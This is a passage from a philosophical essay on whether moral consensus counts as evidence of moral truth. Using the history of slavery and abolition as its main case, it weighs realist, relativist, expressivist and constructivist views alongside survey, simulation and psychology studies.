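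Power explains much more of how abolition spread. Brazil banned slave imports in 1831 but hardly enforced the ban until British warships entered its harbours in 1850. The sultan of Zanzibar closed his slave market in 1873 under the threat of a British blockade. European governments cited slavery as a reason for conquering Africa, although their officials often tolerated it once in charge. Slavery remained legal in the interior of Sierra Leone under British rule until 1928. Ethiopia promised to suppress slavery in order to join the League of Nations in 1923, and Saudi Arabia abolished it when it wanted American support against Egypt.

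The nearly 200 countries that now reject slavery did not all come to that view independently. Many were colonies of the same few empires or signed treaties under pressure from the same few governments. Korea may be a partial exception. Its government freed about 66,000 of its own slaves in 1801, when it had very little contact with the West. But many government slaves had already run away, and freeing the rest turned them into taxpayers, so moral conviction may not have been the main reason.

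Even if outside pressure led a country to abolish slavery, it may not explain why the country never brought slavery back. After 1945, dozens of colonies became independent and rejected much of what their rulers had imposed, but none made slavery legal again. This is some evidence that their people had come to reject slavery for themselves. The evidence is weaker because these countries still faced pressure from treaties and foreign opinion.

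During the Second World War, Nazi Germany put some 12 million foreigners to forced labour, though almost everyone there had regarded slavery as a thing of the past. Huemer can treat this as an interruption in a long trend, but it shows that a society can lose a moral insight it seemed to have secured.

### Anderson on power and protest

In *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress* (2014), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson explains abolition by arguing that power distorts moral judgement. People who can make others serve them easily come to believe that they are entitled to that service, and those who serve them are not free to disagree. Thinking harder does not help much, because the powerful reason from the same distorted judgements. Their views improve when the people they have wronged protest in ways they cannot ignore. This account depends neither on perceiving moral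 truths nor on mere pressure.

Britain is Anderson's main example. Olaudah Equiano, a former slave, published an account of his life in 1789 and toured the country to promote it. In 1792 the public sent Parliament more than 500 petitions against the slave trade. Tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica rebelled at the end of 1831, and Parliament passed the law to free them less than two years later. Abolition then served as an experiment, because planters had predicted that freed slaves would take revenge on white people or refuse to work. There was no massacre, and although many freed people left the plantations, they worked on land of their own.

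On this account, we can tell that a change of view was an improvement from how it came about, even if we do not yet know the moral truth. Suppose a manager believes that the night shift has an easy job, then changes her mind after working it for a week and listening to the staff. Even if we know nothing about the night shift, we can say that her new opinion is probably better than her old one. If she had instead come to think the job easy after forbidding the staff to complain, we should trust her new opinion less.

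White southerners also changed their minds about slavery. Many of their leaders called it an evil in the 1780s, but by the 1840s many called it a positive good. Meanwhile, southern states suppressed antislavery writing, and from 1836 to 1844 the US House of Representatives refused to consider petitions against slavery. Southerners were therefore hearing less from the enslaved as their opinion changed, whereas the British had been hearing more. An observer in 1840 could have noticed this difference without first deciding whether slavery was wrong, so it is the kind of test we need to justify preferring the abolitionists' agreement to Furman's.

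Critics object that Anderson draws strong conclusions from very few cases. The course of abolition varied between countries. Mauritania fits Anderson's theory well, since descendants of slaves founded a movement called El Hor in 1978 and protested against the sale of a woman shortly before the government abolished slavery. But Saudi Arabia abolished slavery by decree, without a mass movement of slaves. Animals and small children have never organised a protest, yet many countries have passed laws to protect them, so moral views can improve without protest by those who are wronged. Some mass movements against oppression have also brought tyrants to power. One might trust argument more than protest, since it is usually easier to argue well for something true than for something false.

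These objections show that protest is neither necessary nor sufficient for moral improvement. They don't refute a weaker version of Anderson's account, in which people with power over others tend to misjudge what they owe them, and hearing from the people under their power tends to correct the mistake. Argument can also correct it, but it works better when the people who know most about the wrong can take part.

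### Whether values are converging now

If reason has been leading nearly every country towards liberal values, and faster in recent decades, we would expect countries' values to have become more alike. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, found that on the whole they have not. They used answers to 40 World Values Survey questions from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. For each question, they measured how widely the countries' average answers were spread. The spread grew for 27 of the 40 questions. It increased by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61% on euthanasia, and 42% on whether obedience is an important quality in children.

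Australia and Pakistan, for example, diverged in two ways. Between the first survey and the latest, the share of people who named obedience as important in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. Acceptance of divorce rose in both countries, but faster in Australia. On a scale from 0 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable), Australia's average rose from 0.45 to 0.74 and Pakistan's from 0.10 to 0.15, which widened the gap from 0.35 to 0.59.

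Huemer could accept the second pattern, since some countries may see a moral truth sooner than others. It is harder for him to explain the opposite movements, or the finding that average support for these liberal values hardly changed in Asia and Africa while it rose in Europe, the Americas and Oceania. A realist could say that these questions are still in dispute, as slavery was in 1840, and that agreement will come later. But then forty years of convergence or divergence would be little evidence about whether moral truth is guiding opinion.

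Jackson and Medvedev also found that neighbouring countries have become more alike. This may be because people pick up values from those they have most contact with, as we would suspect from Galton's problem, but neighbours may also have grown alike because their economies did. The divergence was greatest in the first five of the survey's seven rounds and has since levelled off.

The survey has no question about slavery, presumably because hardly anyone would defend it to an interviewer, so the results do not show that agreement about slavery is breaking down. A survey like this one will tend to understate how much people agree, because questions that everyone answers the same way are of little use for comparing countries. The results do show that the agreement on slavery is not typical of moral questions, and that we cannot infer from it that other disputes will end the same way.

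### Whether our own society agrees on a grave wrong

If nearly every society accepted slavery until about 1800, the agreement around a person living then would have badly misled him. The philosopher Evan Williams applies this to the present in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015). Almost every past society we know of did something terrible on a large scale while most of its members saw nothing wrong with it. These societies kept slaves, persecuted people for their religion, fought wars of conquest or denied women basic rights. Many of their members were as sincere and confident as we are. It would be surprising if ours were the first society to avoid such an error, so Williams concludes that we are probably making one now.

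One objection is that the past cases are not independent. Many slaveholding societies inherited the practice or copied it from others, so a thousand such societies do not amount to a thousand separate failures. This objection is weaker than it might seem, because Williams can point to different kinds of wrongs as well as many societies. Even a society that avoided slavery would probably have done something else on the list.

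Another objection is that we have learned from these mistakes. Many countries now allow open criticism and give a vote to people whom earlier societies ignored. If Anderson is right about what corrects moral errors, these changes should make us less likely to be wronging people who can speak for themselves. They give much less protection to those who cannot protest, such as farm animals and people not yet born. Williams also argues that a society can go wrong in a great many ways. It has to be right about whose interests count, what harms them, and how to weigh conflicting interests, and a serious mistake about any of these could be catastrophic.

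The argument gives us little reason to doubt any particular belief. Suppose our society agrees on a hundred serious moral questions, and each answer independently has a 99% chance of being correct. The chance that all hundred are correct is about 37%. We could therefore be 99% confident of each answer, including that slavery is wrong, and still think we are probably wrong about at least one.

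## What consensus can show on different views of moral truth

A person can be 99% confident that slavery is wrong without having any opinion about what makes that claim true. The argument so far has assumed moral realism. Agreement has a different role under other views of moral truth, and under some it matters far more than it does under realism.

### Realism and access to moral facts

For a realist, agreement can at most be evidence that a moral claim is true, but never makes it true. Agreement among thermometers is evidence of the temperature because heat affects their readings. If moral facts had no influence on what people believe, people would accept a claim just as often if it were false, so their agreement would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and would not be evidence either way.

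Suppose we are only 50% sure that moral facts influence opinion, and that if they don't, each of the ten independent communities discussed earlier is equally likely to endorse or reject the claim. The ratio for ten endorsements falls from 57.7 to about 6.5.

The philosopher David Wiggins wrote, in a sentence quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "If X is true, then X will under favourable circumstances command convergence." This implies that a lack of convergence counts against a claim, but only where circumstances are favourable. They were not favourable in Charleston in 1822, so the lack of a consensus against slavery there is little evidence that slavery was permissible. Wiggins's sentence does not imply that whatever people converge on is true, since people may also converge on a convenient error.

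A realist could reject Wiggins's principle and say that moral facts may stay hidden from us forever, in which case consensus would confirm nothing. Few realists want to say this. Russ Shafer-Landau, himself a realist, calls the position logically coherent but says it has "about zero appeal".

### Mackie's argument and Enoch's replies

The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued in *Ethics* (1977) that there are no moral facts. One of his arguments starts from the variation in moral codes between societies, periods and social classes. He thought this variation was better explained by differences in ways of life than by mostly distorted perceptions of objective values. For example, he thought people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the other way round. He attributed disagreement among scientists, by contrast, to a lack of evidence.

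The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Mackie's explanation, that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, is neutral about whether moral facts exist. Monogamy might be good even if people approve of it only from habit. So the argument does not refute realism, but it supplies a debunking explanation, which applies to agreement as well as to disagreement. If planters approved of slavery because they lived by it, their agreement was not evidence that they were right, and the same is true of people today if they condemn slavery only because they live by wages.

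Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, separates J. L. Mackie's argument from several others that people confuse with it. The crudest is that the ancient Greeks thought slavery permissible and we don't, so there is no fact of the matter. This doesn't follow, because the Greeks may have been wrong. The argument would work if realists had to say that moral truths are self-evident, meaning that nobody who understands them can doubt them, but Enoch thinks realists should not say that.

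He answers J. L. Mackie by offering other explanations of moral disagreement, above all self-interest. He says it would be surprising if the South had thought slavery wrong and the North had seen nothing wrong with it. Self-interest also explains why people disagree less about mathematics, since a theorem rarely conflicts with anyone's interests.

This is a good defence of realism, but it makes consensus less useful to the realist. The more interests shape moral beliefs, the less we learn from agreement among people who share those interests. Enoch himself mentions Peter Singer and Peter Unger, who argue that we should give almost all our money to famine relief. Nearly everyone thinks we are obliged to give less. But anyone who agreed with Singer and Unger would have to give up most of what they own or think themselves a terrible person, so this near-consensus is weak evidence that the two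 are wrong.

Another argument against moral realism appeals to disagreements in which neither side seems to be at fault. Enoch compares two careful people who do the same long calculation and get different results. We conclude that at least one of them made a mistake, even if we can't find it, because we already believe that the calculation has one right answer. A realist can say the same about two thoughtful people who disagree about drug laws. Enoch admits that someone with no prior view about realism can't use this reply, and that for such a person the disagreement counts somewhat against realism.

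Enoch also considers Smith and Huemer's argument that realism best explains wide moral agreement. If there is too little agreement to support this argument, realists lose one argument for their view. But Enoch bases his own realism on the claim that we cannot sincerely deliberate about what to do without assuming that there are truths about what to do.

Enoch concludes that disagreement itself counts for almost nothing against realism. He thinks the most serious challenge to realism is to explain how our beliefs could track moral facts at all. Anyone who takes consensus as a sign of moral truth needs the same explanation.

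### Simulating the influence of moral facts

In *A computer simulation of the argument from disagreement*, Gustafsson and Peterson (2010) asked whether moral facts would lead people to agree. Each of their 50 simulated people has an opinion about a practice such as abortion, on a scale from 0 (complete condemnation) to 1 (the highest praise). In every round, people move towards the average of the opinions near their own, but they give their own opinion 200 times as much weight as that average. Authorities such as churches and influential books attract some of them for a while. Political shifts move a block of opinions at once, and when a person dies, a successor with a slightly different opinion replaces them.

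Without a moral fact, the simulated people still disagreed after 1,000 rounds. Gustafsson and Peterson then added a fact, which pulled everyone towards one point on the scale. Even when this pull was a third as strong as a single authority's, consensus emerged fairly soon. They repeated the simulation 10,000 times with randomly altered settings and got broadly similar results. Since people still disagree about abortion, Gustafsson and Peterson concluded that moral facts about it probably do not exist or do not noticeably affect our opinions.

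Much depends on how Gustafsson and Peterson modelled the moral fact. It influences everyone in every round, however far they are from the truth, while most of the authorities soon fade and attract only people who already partly agree with them. Interests can also influence people constantly, as a planter's income did. When Gustafsson and Peterson added permanent authorities, the simulated people kept disagreeing. The two researchers thought most of these results were unrealistic, because people settled on an authority's view and never left it. But they acknowledged that moral facts could coexist with lasting disagreement if the permanent authorities were weaker and there was more random change.

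Consensus also formed without any facts. In the simplest version, people who considered only opinions within 0.1 of their own ended up in separate camps, while those who considered opinions within 0.3 all soon agreed. Their agreement showed only that they were willing to consider each other's opinions.

Vallinder and Olsson (2013), in *Do computer simulations support the Argument from Disagreement?*, used a different program and got a different result. Their simulated people consult their own moral judgement about a claim that is either true or false, exchange arguments, and adjust both their confidence in the claim and their trust in each other. When everyone's own judgement was no better than chance, opinion in the average society split evenly. When their judgement was right 75% of the time, most people in the average society accepted the truth, but perhaps 30% did not. So if moral facts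 do influence opinion, we should expect a lasting split of about 70 to 30, which Vallinder and Olsson think is typical of deep moral conflicts.

Reliable judges can even split 50-50 if they distrust each other. Suppose two people both lean towards a claim, and each thinks the other is usually wrong. Hearing the other argue for the claim makes each less confident of it. One of them soon doubts it enough to argue against it, and the other takes this as a reason to believe it after all. They end up certain of opposite answers. Thornwell, who called his opponents atheists and communists, may have responded to their arguments in a similar way.

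Neither pair of researchers fitted their model to records of how moral opinion has changed. The simulations therefore show what would follow from various assumptions about people, but not which of them are correct.

### Relativism and the critic of slavery

On the simplest kind of relativism, an act is wrong in a community if most of its members think so. A consensus then proves a moral claim, rather than just supporting it, but only within that community. An abolitionist who told white Charleston in 1822 that slavery was wrong would have been mistaken by definition. She could have become right by persuading most of her neighbours, but she would have had to persuade them while her claim was still false.

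On a more plausible form of relativism, moral truth depends on a community's basic standards, which its members can misapply. A critic could then apply Thornwell's own test of whether slavery hindered piety, and argue that slavery was wrong by a standard its defenders accepted. Their consensus would be only evidence of what their standards implied, and poor evidence, given how much they profited from slavery. But if the slaveholders had consistently given up every standard that slavery violated, then on this view it would have been permissible for them.

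Relativists also have to decide who belongs to the community. In South Carolina, for example, enslaved people were a majority. If they count as members of the same community as their masters, that community had no settled standard that permitted slavery. If they were a separate community, slavery was permissible by the masters' standards and wrong by the slaves', and a relativist has no further standard for choosing between the two.

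If moral claims are true or false only by each community's own standards, agreement between communities does nothing to confirm them. If nearly 200 countries condemn slavery, it is wrong by the standards of each, but no country's verdict makes another's more likely to be correct. It also doesn't matter if the communities got a standard from a common source, because a standard copied from neighbours becomes a community's own once the community accepts it. Coercion and silence still matter, because they can hide what a community's standards are. Most of the Saudi husbands privately accepted a different rule from the one their households followed, so an observer could easily have mistaken the community's standards.

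If Furman and the Baptists of 1995 were both right by their own standards, they do not seem to have really disagreed. Some relativists reply that the two sides had conflicting attitudes even though both spoke truly. Others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, say that both sides were talking about the same claim, whose truth depends on the standards of whoever assesses it. On this view, we can say that Furman was wrong because we assess him by our standards. He could say the same of us with equal justification, so today's consensus would not show that we know better than he did.

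### Expressivism and what "evidence" could mean

Expressivists think that moral judgements express attitudes, such as disapproval, rather than describe facts. On this view, Furman and the abolitionists disagreed in the way two people do when one wants the window open and the other wants it shut. It is then unclear how agreement could confirm that slavery is wrong, because such attitudes are neither true nor false.

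Agreement can still be evidence about the facts that an attitude depends on. If everyone who has lived under a practice hates it, the practice probably hurts them, which gives someone who disapproves of hurting people a reason to disapprove of it. Agreement can also help a person predict her own attitudes. If friends who share her values all turned against a practice after seeing it, she would probably do so too.

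Many expressivists also accept that moral claims can be true, in the thin sense that "it is true that slavery is wrong" means no more than "slavery is wrong". They can then call some people reliable moral judges and use the same calculations as a realist. But on their view, calling a community reliable partly expresses approval of how its members form their attitudes. If Furman and an abolitionist disagreed about whose consensus to trust, they would therefore be having another moral dispute, not a factual one that could settle their dispute about slavery.

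Derek Parfit argued that expressivists about ethics must also be expressivists about what it is rational to believe, and that it then could not be rational to believe anything, including expressivism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds the last step doubtful, because it goes from a theory about what people are doing when they call a belief rational to the conclusion that no belief is rational. If an expressivist can resist that step, she can keep talking about evidence as everyone else does.

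### Constructivism and the agreement people would reach

Constructivists think that moral truth depends on what people would agree to under certain conditions. Rawls supplied the best-known conditions in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. Someone who might turn out to be a slave would hardly choose principles that allow slavery. So for a constructivist who accepts these conditions, slavery is unjust even if every actual society approves of it.

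An actual consensus is then evidence only to the extent that people reached it in circumstances like the stated ones. The members of Furman's convention knew that they were not slaves, so their agreement is almost no evidence of what they would have chosen if they had not known. A realist cares whether a consensus was free and included everyone because these things affect its reliability, whereas for many constructivists they are part of what makes the agreed answer correct.

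These conditions are hard to justify. If people must not know their own place because knowing it would be unfair, the theory begins with a moral claim that no agreement has established. If people need only be consistent and well informed, slaveholders who meet that standard might still agree on slavery. Sharon Street, whose Caligula example appeared earlier, accepts a consequence of this kind, since she thinks a person's reasons depend on that person's own values. Dogramaci (2021), in *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, notes that Street calls herself a constructivist but now describes her view as a form of relativism. On such a view, other people's agreement is evidence of what I ought to do only if their values are like mine.

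### Whether distant communities disagree at all

Street also argues that if there were moral facts independent of us, we would be very unlikely to know them. Evolution could have given us any of a vast number of moral outlooks, nearly all of them mistaken, so believing that ours is correct would be like expecting to win a lottery. Dogramaci replies that these outlooks compete only if they involve the same concepts. If I say that torture is wrong and you say that it isn't, but we mean different things by "wrong", we may both be right. He is not even sure that ancient Egyptians and Aztecs disagreed about whether it is "permissible" to cut out the heart of a human sacrifice.

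To settle this, we need a theory of what people's words and thoughts are about. One approach that Dogramaci finds attractive is to interpret people, within limits, so that as many of their beliefs as possible are true. If foreigners apply a word to foxes and never to dogs, we translate it as "fox", because translating it as "dog" would make them always wrong about dogs. Similarly, if Aztec priests applied some word to every sacrifice their rites demanded, it may have meant something closer to "required by the rites" than to "morally permissible". Their agreement would then not conflict with our view that human sacrifice is wrong.

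Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons imagined a case that supports the opposite conclusion. On a planet they call Moral Twin Earth, people use the word "right" to guide their actions, as we do, but they apply it according to certain duties, while we apply it to whatever produces the most happiness. Horgan and Timmons think that if we argued with these people about what is right, we would plainly be disagreeing. Dogramaci has no firm intuition about such cases and points out that people can disagree about what to do without disagreeing about whether a claim is true. The Spanish friars and the Aztec priests certainly had the first kind of disagreement, over whether the sacrifices should continue.

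If Dogramaci is right, apparent agreement between distant communities is as open to doubt as apparent disagreement. When ten peoples condemn theft in words that we translate as "wrong", they confirm a single claim only if those words mean the same thing. If we set aside the Aztecs' approval of sacrifice because their concepts differed from ours, we can't then count their condemnation of theft as support for our own view.

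A difference in concepts can't explain the American dispute about slavery. Furman and McLeod used the same English words, cited the same letter of Paul, and agreed on most questions of right and wrong.

### How people reason from consensus

Most people have never studied these theories, but they do seem to use consensus to judge what kind of truth a moral claim has. In experiments reported in *Rational learners and metaethics*, Ayars and Nichols (2020) found that people infer from agreement that a claim is true for everyone and not just relative to a culture. A claim seemed more universal to participants when the vast majority accepted it than when a bare majority did. In a final study, participants who rejected universal truth still thought that very unusual positions were mistaken, and did not conclude that any opinion is as good as another.

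Ayars and Nichols argue that it can be sensible to infer from wide agreement on a moral question that one answer is correct for everyone. If one answer is correct for everyone and people are fairly good at finding it, most of them should give the same answer. If the correct answer varies from group to group, we should expect more division. But large majorities also form when people get their views from a common source. In 1750, the same inference would have suggested to most people that slavery was permissible everywhere.

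In *Simulating Metaethics*, Becklloyd and Sytsma (2019) used computer simulations to test a further problem, which is that inferring moral truth from consensus works only if people form their moral beliefs largely independently. Suppose someone hears that most people condemn gambling, infers that there is a universal truth about it, and then condemns it too, to be consistent. The next person to count opinions will include hers, although she formed it only in response to the others. People who reason from consensus therefore make it less reliable evidence for everyone after them.

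People are also poor at noticing when agreement is not independent. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reports four experiments in which people failed to distinguish a true consensus from a false one, where everyone relies on a single original source. So the experiments by Ayars and Nichols show that people draw a conclusion from consensus, but not that they check whether the agreement is independent, which is what would justify the conclusion.

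Consensus also affects people's moral judgements. Kimbrough and Thrasher (2025), in *Rethinking the moral–conventional divide*, gave 731 people six short stories, five of them about moral matters, and varied whether an act followed or broke the local consensus. The same person judged an act more leniently when the community in the story approved of it, even if the act harmed someone. The approval of an authority made almost no difference. The effect of consensus was larger when the story took place in the distant past or in an alien setting.

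Many psychologists have defined moral judgements as those that do not change with other people's opinions, so this result is a problem for their definition. But it does not show that people are right to change their judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* warns of a similar mistake, in which authors show that a judgement is a moral one and then write as though they had shown it to be true.

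The participants may have had good reasons, since local approval in an unfamiliar place can be a clue to what an act means there or whom it hurts. They may have been relativists, or they may have gone along with the crowd. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Going along with the crowd would have made slavery seem more acceptable to a visitor in Charleston.
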